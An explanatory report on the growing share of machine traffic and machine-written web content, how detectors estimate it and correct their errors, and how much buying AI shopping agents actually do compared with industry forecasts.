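Much larger shares are possible by the same logic. In August 2026 Cloudflare's chief financial officer, Thomas Seifert, predicted that non-human traffic could be as much as 1,000 times human traffic in five years, without human traffic falling. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) reports the forecast and an example from Prince, in which a person shopping for a camera might check five retailers while an agent checks 5,000 websites. If people gave agents as many tasks of this kind as they did themselves, the ratio would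 be 1,000 to 1, and every request would still be made on a person's behalf. Seifert admitted that his predictions had been wrong before, and Cloudflare sells services for handling such traffic.

Today's traffic looks little like the example, however. Few of the recognised requests come from a fetcher working for a waiting user. More than half of all page requests come from non-AI bots, and it is mostly unknown whom those bots work for.

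Repeated crawling is a less reliable sign of human interest. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has argued that more than half of the crawling by bots it considers legitimate fetches pages that have not changed since the last visit. Some of this is unavoidable, since a crawler has to look at a page to find out whether it has changed. But crawlers might keep fetching the guide to wide shoes for months after runners had lost all interest in it.

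A small machine share of traffic would not rule out decoupling either. The two booksellers' programs that bid up the price of the book about flies made so few price changes that they would barely affect any count of web requests.

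## How much newly published web content is written by machines?

Machines write, or help to write, between a third and a half of new web pages in English, according to the main studies. Their share of the whole web is smaller, because many pages are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Estimates for summer 2026 range from 10% to 24% of all pages. The range is wide partly because the studies count different things and partly because software that detects machine-written text makes mistakes.

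### Pages, articles and websites

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 web snapshots by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives public web pages. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

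That 35% comes from a small and unusual group of pages. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in each snapshot carry a publication date in their code, so at most about 1,500 of the 10,000 could count, and some of those were older than ChatGPT. Pew Research Center, which published the study, warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web. News articles and blog posts usually carry a date, while a plumber's home page usually doesn't. Still, the two figures fit together. If the software flags 35% of new pages and 1% of old ones, it will flag 10% of the sample when about a quarter of the pages are new:

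0.26 × 35% + 0.74 × 1% ≈ 10%

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at new material. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive, another nonprofit library of web pages, for August 2022 to May 2025. They took the oldest saved copy of each page and tested its longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, AI had written or assisted with about 35% of newly published websites.

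Pew cites this result in support of its own 35%, but the match is partly a coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues' figure covers a few months in 2025, whereas Pew's is an average over pages dated from late 2022 to July 2026. If the share rose during that time, it must be above 35% for the newest pages in Pew's sample.

The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, which collected 55,400 English-language articles and lists dated between January 2020 and March 2026. AI wrote most of the text in 36% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and in 48% after two years. The share has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Companies order articles in bulk to attract visitors from search engines, so AI probably writes a larger share of articles than of other new pages.

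Two other studies count differently. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) tested 15 pages from each website to find sites whose text comes mostly from machines. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected the result for errors.

| Study | What it counted | Detector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
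| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The dated pages among them that are newer than ChatGPT | Open Pangram | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | about 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | about 50% |
| He and Govindan | English websites with mostly machine-written text, January to July 2026 | Binoculars | 20.9% |
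| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected | 24% |

The machine-written share is flat in Graphite's data, but in Visokay and colleagues' data it is rising faster than before, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 compared with 4.6 in the two years before. A flat share of new articles can still raise the share of all pages, because new articles join an archive of older, human-written pages. But if pages appeared at a steady pace, that rise would slow as the overall share approached 50%. The acceleration therefore probably comes from pages that Graphite doesn't count. Visokay and colleagues found that almost four-fifths of the increase since December 2021 came from the domains with the weakest position in the web's network of links. These domains belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals,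 and many of their pages are not articles.

All of these figures are far below an early forecast. A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

### How detectors work, and how to correct their errors

Few web pages state whether a machine wrote them, so all of these studies rely on detectors, programs that estimate this from the text. Most of the studies use software from Pangram, a company that trains a language model on texts labelled as human, AI-edited or AI-generated. The model learns which patterns go with each label and then scores new texts.

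Binoculars needs no labelled examples. It measures how well one language model predicts the words of a text, and compares this with how well that model predicts the choices of a second, similar model. If the text is unusually predictable by that standard, Binoculars classes it as machine-written. Human writing that is familiar to language models can therefore cause false alarms. The system built by He and Govindan classed a website that hosts the Bible as machine-written, because the Bible is often in language models' training data.

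Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and specificity is the share of human-written texts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged texts are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true share gives a formula that statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

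true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 35% of pages. Then the true share is

(0.35 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.89 ≈ 38%

The true share is higher than the flagged share because the detector misses more AI-written pages than it wrongly flags human ones. If the same detector flags only 1% of pages, the result is very different:

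(0.01 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0 / 0.89 = 0

Pew found that about 1% of pages on .gov and .edu domains showed signs of AI writing in 2026, but all of those pages could have been flagged by mistake. Pew's detector also flagged about 1% of all pages from before ChatGPT, when there was very little AI text to find. The latest .gov figure, 0.76% of 669 pages, amounts to five pages.

Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimates are higher, at about 6% for both kinds of domain. But their model also attributed almost 2% of .gov pages in December 2021 to AI, so part of that 6% is probably error as well.

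Error rates measured on test texts don't always hold on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to wrongly flag 1% of human-written test texts as AI-written. Among web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those mixing English with another language, apparently because of features in the websites' templates. It also caught only 36% of AI-written test texts in languages other than English. Their statistical model therefore estimates error rates separately for different kinds of page, which makes its results more trustworthy than a raw count. Its 17% estimate for pages without English still depends heavily on this correction.

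Detector errors alone can't explain the largest disagreement between these studies. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 33% of English-only pages. A month earlier, Pew had found it on 10% of English pages, using the same archive and detector. Visokay and colleagues measured the detector's sensitivity on English text at about 0.73. Correcting Pew's figure with that sensitivity and a specificity of 0.99 raises it only to about 13%.

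The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team prepared and tested the pages. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard text, then excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters left, about 42% of the archive's captures. Pew tested the whole body text, which may often have included human-written menus. Pew's detector setting also produced fewer false alarms, so it probably missed more AI text. A third may therefore be a fair estimate for English pages with substantial text, but too high for English pages in general.

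### Edited text and evasion

Suppose the runner writes a review of her new shoes and asks an assistant to improve the wording. Pew's method would count the page if the detector scored it at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). Dolezal and colleagues include AI-assisted text in their 35%. Graphite would count the review only if the AI-written and AI-assisted parts together exceeded the human part. He and Govindan tried to exclude such cases. When they had language models polish the pages of 328 human-written websites, their system misclassified at most three of the sites in any trial.

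Estimates depend just as much on the choice of detector. Visokay and colleagues report that Open Pangram flagged 94% of essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI, while Binoculars flagged 34%. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* notes that people also use AI for outlining. Detectors may miss this use because an outline leaves few traces in the wording.

New models can make a detector obsolete. In April 2025, He and Govindan made 45 websites with an AI tool from the website builder Wix, and their system recognised nearly all of them. Wix overhauled the tool in September 2026, and the system then recognised none of 67 new sites. It also missed every website that the researchers made with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites, but using it for the whole study would have cost more than 300 times as much. He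 and Govindan therefore treat their 20.9% as a lower limit.

Commercial detectors also miss some AI-generated text, and their makers' accuracy claims are hard to verify because the data and methods are secret, as *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) points out. Graphite tested its three detectors on articles it had generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and on average each missed less than 2% of them. But in *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-generated.

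Some of those 105 articles may have been written by humans, which would make 31% too high. If Graphite's detectors wrongly flag 2% of human articles and miss 2% of AI articles, the correction formula gives a true share of 50%, matching Graphite's estimate. If they instead miss 31% of AI articles, the formula gives about 72%.

### What people come across

In June 2025, about half of new articles were AI-generated, but such articles made up a much smaller share of Google results. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms that month and found that 14% of the articles were AI-generated, as were 7% of those in first place. Graphite used a single detector for this study, with a false alarm rate of 4.2% and a miss rate of 0.6%. Correcting for these errors lowers the 14% to about 10% and the 7%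 to about 3%.

Google's results include many older articles, so AI articles should make up a smaller share of them than of new articles. That doesn't explain why AI articles also ranked lower than human ones for the same search term. Google's ranking may favor human writing, or AI articles may appear more often on websites that few others link to. The gap in rank was much smaller on Bing, where He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches in 2025. Of the websites they could classify, 13.6% had mostly machine-written text. Those sites had a median rank of 12, compared with 11 for the rest, and at least one of them appeared in the top ten for 44% of the searches.

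AI assistants cite machine-written pages about as often as search engines list them. In Graphite's study, AI had generated 18% of the articles that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment and tested 19,154 of the cited sources. About 16% were AI-generated, and the share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Their study used the detector that had missed 31% of the known AI articles, so the real shares may well be higher.

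Among newspapers, too, machine writing is more common at those with fewer readers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska et al., 2025) tested 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025, and found that AI had written all or part of 9.1% of them. The share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Only 7 of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

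The web's link structure shows the same pattern. Visokay and colleagues grouped domains by PageRank and found AI text on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the least central group.

So people probably see less machine-written text than a random sample of new pages would suggest, but none of these studies measured visits or reading time. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human-written ones but did not measure it.

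Graphite also suggests that the share of AI articles stopped growing because publishers noticed that these articles did badly in search. If so, publishers still limit what they produce based on how much attention it gets. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but Graphite offers no evidence from publishers.

### Effects on the web's text

Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about what AI is doing to the web by checking whether months with more AI text also differed in other ways. They found clear evidence for two. The first is that texts are becoming more alike in meaning. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared pairs of texts. Similarity was higher in months with more AI text (correlation 0.47, *p* = 0.004), and AI-written or AI-assisted pages were 33% more similar to one another than human-written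 pages were.

The second is that writing is becoming more cheerful. Months with more AI text had more pages with a positive tone (correlation 0.56, *p* = 0.0003). On a scale from 0 to 1, the average positive score was 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for human ones. Monthly correlations can mislead because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the amount of AI text. The direct comparisons between AI and human pages make the results more convincing.

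The study had fifty people check factual claims from the sampled pages and found that months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims (correlation −0.19, *p* = 0.27). This is weak evidence that AI text is as accurate as human text, because human-written pages made up most of every monthly sample and would dilute any difference. Russell and colleagues compared newspaper articles directly and found that 41% of those labelled as AI-generated contained made-up claims. Articles flagged for AI were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain such claims.

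The results on style are also uncertain. Dolezal and colleagues surveyed American adults, and 83% leaned towards the view that a uniform voice is replacing individual writing styles. They found no significant sign of this, but they measured style by counting the three-character sequences that texts share, which is rather crude. Pew found that among pages newer than ChatGPT, em dashes had roughly doubled in frequency since 2023, and phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled, though they were still rare.

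Similarity could increase further if AI systems take their answers from pages that other AI systems wrote. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026) describes a simulation in which Graphite asked models questions such as which restaurant in San Francisco is best. In the first round, the models could consult real web pages. Graphite then turned their answers into articles for them to consult in later rounds, and the models became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations. Axios notes that the simulation doesn't prove the same thing is happening on the real web, and that Graphite sells advice on visibility in AI search.

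### What authorship shows about steering

A machine can write a page that people want and read. The owner of the shoe website may have a language model write a guide to wide shoes because runners are searching for one, and could still tell from visits to the guide if runners' tastes changed. Pages that programs write for other programs are a separate case because they involve fewer people.

Most owners of machine-written websites seem to want human visitors. He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as advertisements or a paid service, on 79.6% of the machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Many of the machine-written sites belonged to plumbers, clinics and similar businesses, and had an appointment form.

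Only 3.1% of these sites had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, which suggests that they depend more on single visits than on returning readers. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and attributed all its posts to one invented author. Another group of 32 sites had no advertisements but linked to other websites, whose owners were paying a Russian network to improve their position in search results. The text on those 32 sites was there mainly to influence a ranking program, although the customers presumably wanted a higher rank in order to reach people.

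Cheaper writing also reduces the number of visits a page needs to break even. In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, a guide cost $700 a month to keep up to date and earned the publisher 2 cents per visit, so it needed 35,000 visits. If a language model could do the same work for $5, the guide would need only 250. The shoelace guide, with 2,000 visits, would then be worth keeping.

That is good for the few people who care about shoelaces. But it also makes a page's existence much weaker evidence that anybody wants it. If each guide costs $5, a publisher could leave hundreds of unread ones online and lose very little, so readers' choices would have less influence over what the site contains.

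## How much buying do AI agents do, and have the forecasts of machine customers held up?

AI agents have completed very few purchases so far. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payments company Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Over the same days in 2025, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds. Most of the far larger figures for AI shopping count people who clicked a link in an AI assistant, or purchases that AI influenced in some way. Forecasts of "machine customers" use an even broader definition, which can include a printer that orders its own ink.

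### What counts as a machine customer

The research firm Gartner (2023) defines a machine customer as a nonhuman economic actor that obtains goods or services in exchange for payment. Its analysts Don Scheibenreif and Mark Raskino expect machine customers to develop in three stages.

A *bound customer* follows rules a person has set and buys only within one company's system. HP Instant Ink, which sends new cartridges when a printer runs low, is one of Gartner's examples. An *adaptable customer* also follows a person's rules, but it can make its own choices in certain tasks with very little supervision. Gartner puts automated trading in this category. An *autonomous customer* has a lot of discretion and handles most steps of a purchase. The runner's shopping agent would come close to this last stage if she let it buy new shoes every spring without asking.

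A bound customer needs almost no human attention, but its orders can closely follow its owner's behaviour. If the printer's owner stopped printing, the orders would stop too. A rise in the price of ink would affect them much less, at least until the owner noticed the bill.

Gartner's concept of a machine customer becomes very broad when it includes devices that might buy something one day. Scheibenreif said in 2023 that more machines than people had the potential to act as buyers. He cited 9.7 billion connected devices, including smart lighting and surveillance cameras, though few of those cameras have ever made a purchase.

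### The forecasts for 2026

In another press release from March 2023, Gartner (2023) predicted that machine customers would account for 20% of inbound customer-service contacts by 2026. That figure includes machines that buy nothing, such as a virtual assistant that reports a fault for its owner or collects information about a product.

The year is almost over, and there seems to be no public count to check the 20% against. Gartner warned that organisations without a strategy for machine customers would have no good way to tell them from people, so such a company could receive a fifth of its enquiries from software without knowing it. An interim forecast of 100 million service requests from smart products by 2024 is just as hard to check.

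Gartner's *Forecast Analysis* (Arnott, Scheibenreif and Middleton, 2025) predicted in December 2025 that the number of consumer devices acting as machine customers would grow by 25% to 1.8 billion in 2026. This implies that about 1.44 billion already existed in 2025, so the 2026 forecast mostly extends a trend. Gartner expects 4.2 billion by 2030.

Even if the 1.8 billion figure is accurate, it is a poor measure of how much machines buy, because it counts devices rather than purchases. A printer that orders ink every month and one that has ordered a single cartridge each add one to the total.

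### How an agent completes a purchase

Most shopping agents now buy through the same web pages that people use. Forter's *Agentic BFCM 2026* (2026) describes how, based on orders at the online shops that Forter helps protect against fraud. Suppose the runner asks Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, to buy her a pair of shoes. Muse opens a shop's website, looks through the products, adds a pair to the cart and fills in the delivery form.

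Muse then has to pay. If the runner has connected it to Link, Stripe's digital wallet, it sends Link a request to spend a certain amount. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that Link notifies her of the request and gives Muse a means of payment only after she has reviewed and approved it. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse can use her saved payment method. For other shops, according to Stripe, Link issues a single-use virtual card for the purchase she approved. Muse can enter its number in the payment form as she would enter her own.

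The other route is a checkout protocol, such as the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) that ChatGPT uses. The agent then doesn't have to find buttons or risk misreading forms. Google introduced its own Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026 with support from more than 20 partners, including Visa and Mastercard, according to the Universal Commerce Protocol Blog.

However, an agent can use the protocol only at shops that support it. Other built-in checkouts have similar limits. Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026) notes that Perplexity's Instant Buy works only for American customers, and only at shops that have integrated PayPal's checkout.

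Forter's figures for the week of 23 November show that agents using ordinary web pages have pulled well ahead. The average order values cover September to November.

| Agent | Share of agent orders | Average order | Checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | 53% | $229 | Shop's own pages |
| Grok (xAI) | 19% | $283 | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 18% | $238 | ACP |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Shop's own pages |
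| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | 2% | $235 | Shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | UCP |

The agents that use shops' own pages placed 80% of the orders, up from 15% in the week of 7 September. Forter first detected Muse two weeks later, and Muse's arrival probably explains much of the increase.

Orders through protocols still grew in absolute terms, because agent orders as a whole grew about sixteenfold in those three months. If there had been 100 agent orders in early September, 85 would have gone through a protocol and 15 through ordinary pages. By late November there would have been 1,600, with 320 through a protocol, nearly four times as many as before, and 1,280 through ordinary pages. Most of the growth therefore came through checkouts built for people, even while companies were building separate ones for machines.

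### Visits that AI assistants sent

The best-known figures from Cyber Week, the days around Black Friday and Cyber Monday, cover people who reached a shop from an AI assistant and then shopped for themselves. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that AI-referred traffic to American retail websites rose 91% from the previous Cyber Monday. Adobe, whose software many retailers use to analyse their visitors, measures this traffic by "consumers clicking on a link".

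The growth is slowing. Adobe also reports that visits rose 1,373% over two years, to 14.73 times their 2024 level. They grew by a factor of 1.91 this year, so they must have grown by a factor of about 7.7 between 2024 and 2025.

These visitors were valuable to the shops. They were 72% more likely than others to buy something, and each visit brought in 103% more revenue. People who have already compared products in a chat may simply be closer to a decision when they arrive. But there are still few of them. Wahba cites an analysis by the consulting firm Bain & Company which found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. If the share on Cyber Monday was 1%, and each of these visits was worth 2.03 times as much as another, their share of revenue was:

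(0.01 × 2.03) ÷ (0.01 × 2.03 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 2%

That would be about $310 million of the $15.6 billion that Americans spent online that day. All of it came from people who looked at a shop's pages and chose something, so the shops received much the same attention signal as they would from visitors sent by a search engine.

### Sales that AI influenced

The business-software company Salesforce uses a much wider measure. Before Cyber Week, it projected that AI would drive $75.8 billion, or 21%, of $357 billion in online sales worldwide, International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) reports. Forter explains that figures for AI-influenced sales count purchases in which AI played any part. The runner's purchase could count even if an assistant only suggested a brand and she did everything else herself.

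This measure hardly changes with what agents do. TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元* (2026) gives expected growth of 13% for AI-influenced sales and 6% for all online sales. These rates imply that AI influenced about 20% of sales in 2025, before Muse existed. A rise to 21% in the year when agents became able to pay suggests that their own purchases are a very small part of the total.

The $75.8 billion was also a forecast. *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (Agile Brand Guide, 2026) republished Salesforce's later results, which show that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. This doesn't confirm that AI influenced a fifth of spending, because it measures how many shoppers started with AI rather than how much they spent.

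Some of the AI that influences sales belongs to the shops. Wahba cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's shopping assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in a year, or 2% of the company's business. That assistant acts for Amazon, whereas Muse is supposed to act for the buyer.

### Orders that agents placed

The $20 million that Stripe recorded equals 0.05% of the $40 billion it processed over the same days of 2025, or one dollar in 2,000. Stripe's total for 2026 was probably higher, which would make the share smaller. But Stripe also handles subscriptions, invoices and other payments unrelated to holiday shopping, so agents' share of retail spending may have been larger.

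Bain separately estimates that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (2026). International Business Times reports that autonomous agents made less than 1% of transactions during Cyber Week.

If agents accounted for between 0.05% and 0.2% of the $357 billion Salesforce projected, they spent between about $180 million and $710 million worldwide. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the spending Salesforce expected AI to influence.

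The sources disagree about the size of a typical agent order. Bain estimates that agents' share of value is half their share of transactions, so their average order must be about half the size of everyone else's. Forter found that agents' orders were larger, averaging $218, compared with $98 for people who bought directly. Travel may pull Forter's figure up, since agents' travel orders averaged $509 over three months. Using one company's averages to convert a share of spending into a share of orders, or the reverse, would therefore be risky.

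### Small share, fast growth

The growth figures look very different from the shares. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders during Cyber Week as in the 2025 peak season, while the value of all the orders it approved rose by 19%. Cheq, a cybersecurity company, saw agent traffic rise a hundredfold in the 45 days after agents such as Muse and Instinct launched, according to Semafor's *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (2026). Lagonsin's *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (2026) reports that agent traffic quadrupled in a month on the platform of commercetools, which makes software for online shops.

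A growth multiple means little without the starting number. Agent orders at a group of shops could grow 197-fold, from 10 one year to 1,970 the next, and still be a tiny share of the shops' sales. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, reported that sales through agents in its Shop app were 3.3 times those of a year earlier, but 24/7 Wall St. points out that Shopify gave no dollar amount.

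Agent traffic can also grow without many purchases, because an agent may compare prices at twenty shops and buy from one or none of them. In August 2025, HUMAN Security found that 86.6% of agent traffic went to product and search pages, and that checkout activity was rare.

The recent pace can't last either. Forter's sixteenfold increase over 90 days means agent orders doubled about every 22 days. If agents started from Stripe's 0.05% and kept growing at that rate, they would be making every payment on Stripe within about eight months. Much of the increase came from the launch of a few products just before the busiest season of the year.

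The season also makes Stripe's growth figures harder to interpret, because people without agents buy more on Black Friday too. *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people spent 95% more through agents on Black Friday than on the previous Friday. The number of people using agents rose by 49%, and one in three was doing so for the first time. If these first-time users buy through agents again in January, that will be better evidence of a lasting habit.

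In Landymore's article, people in the industry interpret the same numbers differently. Brian Stempeck, a cofounder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing". Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, replied in effect that the technology was three months old and that people who used it seemed to be returning. Tedeschi has a point about the age of these products, but Stripe earns money from their payments.

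AI agents make a small share of purchases partly because some sellers restrict them, and that share could rise if those sellers lifted their restrictions. Amazon has closed its site to agents, and eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's limit or block what they can do, according to 24/7 Wall St.

### Do people want agents to buy for them?

People trust AI to advise them much more than to pay for them. Wahba reports that 54% of American adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and that 23% trust it to handle transactions. In Australia, 78% of the 501 consumers in a Salesforce survey trusted the recommendations they got from AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week*.

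There is little sign that trust in AI payments has grown. The Paypers reports that in a 2025 Bain survey of more than 2,000 American consumers, 24% felt comfortable completing a purchase with AI, and the rest mostly worried about privacy and fraud. Wahba's article a year later gives almost the same figure, 23%. The questions differed, so the comparison could miss a modest change, but the two results do not support Bain & Company's (2025) claim that customers' trust was "rising fast".

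In the same 2025 survey, 10% of respondents said they had already completed a purchase using AI. This seems high for a time when few agents could pay for anything. Some may have meant that they bought a product after an assistant recommended it. The same confusion makes sales figures hard to compare.

Bain & Company's *Agentic AI in Retail* found that consumers trust retailers' own agents three times more than outside ones to complete a transaction. Perhaps this is because they already trust the retailer with their card and know where to complain if an order is wrong. The finding weakens a little the idea that people will want an independent agent to represent them against sellers, since many seem to prefer the seller's.

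Distrust can't fully explain the low sales, since far more than 0.05% of people say they would trust AI with a transaction. Many of them may not have tried an agent yet, and agents still make mistakes. In a Visa test, agents found something suitable on only 57% of shopping trips. Others may enjoy choosing things. Bryan MacDonald, a marketing director whom Landymore quotes, said agents can solve shopping, but "it's not really a problem to be solved".

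### Purchases by businesses

Retail figures leave out most of what companies buy from one another. Businesses have used software to reorder stock under fixed rules for decades, and many of those programs would count as "bound customers" under Gartner's definition. There is much less public data on how many companies now let AI agents choose suppliers or pay them. Stripe offers card-issuing tools for businesses' agents, but that does not show how much anyone spends with them.

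The closest evidence concerns requests made through APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or an action from another. Osmonbekov reports that agents issue 70% of the commands used to access data through Stripe's API. At Alpaca, a brokerage firm, agents' share of API requests rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. Like web traffic counts, these figures don't measure purchases, because an agent can check an account balance many times without buying anything.

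Estimates of the "machine economy" are larger, but they measure the work agents do rather than how much they spend. The financial-data company PitchBook estimates that AI agents now handle about $200 billion of work, or about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion in work that people could plausibly hand to them. The startup Forsy puts the value that agents produce at $36 billion a year, less than a fifth of PitchBook's figure. If a company pays for an agent to answer its customers' emails, the company is the buyer and the agent supplies the service.

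PitchBook's Rudy Yang said in July that agents could not yet participate fully in the online economy because nobody had solved payments and liability. Stripe and OpenAI have since made progress on payments, at least for consumers.

### The forecasts for 2030

Gartner's boldest forecast still has four years to run. According to Gartner's *How Machine Customers Will Impact Future Decision Making*, people and companies will delegate at least 25% of all purchasing decisions to machines by 2030. If the forecast meant only online orders by AI agents, Bain's estimate of 0.4% would be a fair starting point:

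25% ÷ 0.4% = 62.5

62.5^(1/4) ≈ 2.8

For the forecast to hold, the agents' share would have to grow 2.8-fold every year for four years. Shopify's agent sales grew faster than that in the past year, so the forecast is not absurd. But such growth can slow quickly: the increase in Adobe's count of AI-referred visits fell from 7.7-fold to 1.9-fold in a single year.

Gartner's phrase "all purchasing decisions" includes those people make in supermarkets and cafés, where AI agents buy almost nothing, so the true starting share is lower than 0.4%. But "machines" could include the 4.2 billion household devices that Gartner expects by then. If every automatic refill counts as a delegated decision, 25% would be easier to reach and would be much weaker evidence about AI.

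Bain's rival forecast is similarly ambiguous. The firm expects agents to account for $300 billion to $500 billion of American online sales by 2030, or 15% to 25% of a total of about $2 trillion, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports. Bain counts transactions that agents "initiate, influence or complete". By that standard the forecast may already be close to true, since Salesforce expected AI to influence 21% of worldwide sales this Cyber Week. Yet Bain & Company also writes that AI will be *completing* up to a quarter of transactions by 2030. Bain estimates that agents complete 0.2% of purchases by value today, about a hundredth of that share.

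Bain expects people to hand over purchases with an exact specification first, such as the cheapest four-pack of a certain battery that can arrive tomorrow, followed by clothes and travel as trust grows. J.P. Morgan also forecasts a share of up to 25% of American online sales, mostly in recurring, low-risk purchases such as groceries and subscriptions. commercetools lists this alongside Morgan Stanley's 10% to 20% and another Gartner forecast that AI platforms will carry out 20% of digital commerce transactions. The numbers are close together, but the forecasters are not all counting the same thing.

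Early purchases do not look much like what J.P. Morgan described. Only 26% of agent orders on Forter's network were under $50. At Shopify, 74% of the purchases it attributed to AI in the third quarter came from outside its 100 most popular categories, which suggests that people use AI more to find unusual things than to restock groceries. Shopify's figure may include people who followed a link and made the payment themselves. Grocery orders could still come later. An agent saves little effort on a weekly order of milk if the user has to approve every payment, and when Stripe introduced its wallet for agents, it was still planning to let people set spending limits in advance.

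## What do publishers and sellers change when the reader is a machine?

Yang and colleagues describe an "agent attention economy" in which publishers and sellers compete to be chosen by software as well as by people. An agent planning a trip could use thousands of websites, databases and other services, but it will call on only a few. The researchers expect services to compete for selection through advertising and better rankings, much as websites compete for clicks. They predict that agents will get their own recommendation engines, referral networks and perhaps advertising auctions. A service would judge its success by how often agents used it, and earn money from per-use fees and from advertisers who want to reach agents.

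Agents don't get bored as human readers do, but they can cite only a limited number of sources in each answer. In Chen and Koudas (2026), *What Drives AI Citations?*, ChatGPT cited an average of two pages per answer and Gemini cited ten. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) found that 43% of the relevant pages in its experiments received no citation.

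Most sellers will have to serve people and agents at once. Abdollahpouri and colleagues think people will readily let an agent reorder printer paper, because they can state exactly what they want and the agent can check that it bought the right thing. Few people could state exactly what they want in a dress for a friend's wedding.

### Data and interfaces built for agents

A person can guess from a photo that a shoe is wide, but an agent can compare shoes more reliably if each shop states the width in a labelled field, along with the price and the sizes in stock. Shops can put these labels in a page's code, often using a shared vocabulary called schema.org, or send the data directly to an AI company.

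Some companies also build interfaces that only software uses. Agents already make most of the data requests to Stripe's API, and Osmonbekov reports that about a quarter of developers now design APIs mainly for agents. More than half worry about agents gaining access without permission. Visa, DoorDash, Stripe and others have launched command-line tools that let agents use short text commands instead of web pages.

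Many of the new entrances use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format through which AI systems call outside tools. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) tried 332,130 MCP addresses in November 2026. About 101,000 answered without a login, and together they offered almost 1.2 million tools. These counts don't show how much agents use the tools. There is some demand for web services built for agents. Exa, one of four startups that raised a combined $515 million this year to build such services, handles 2 billion requests a month, according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026).

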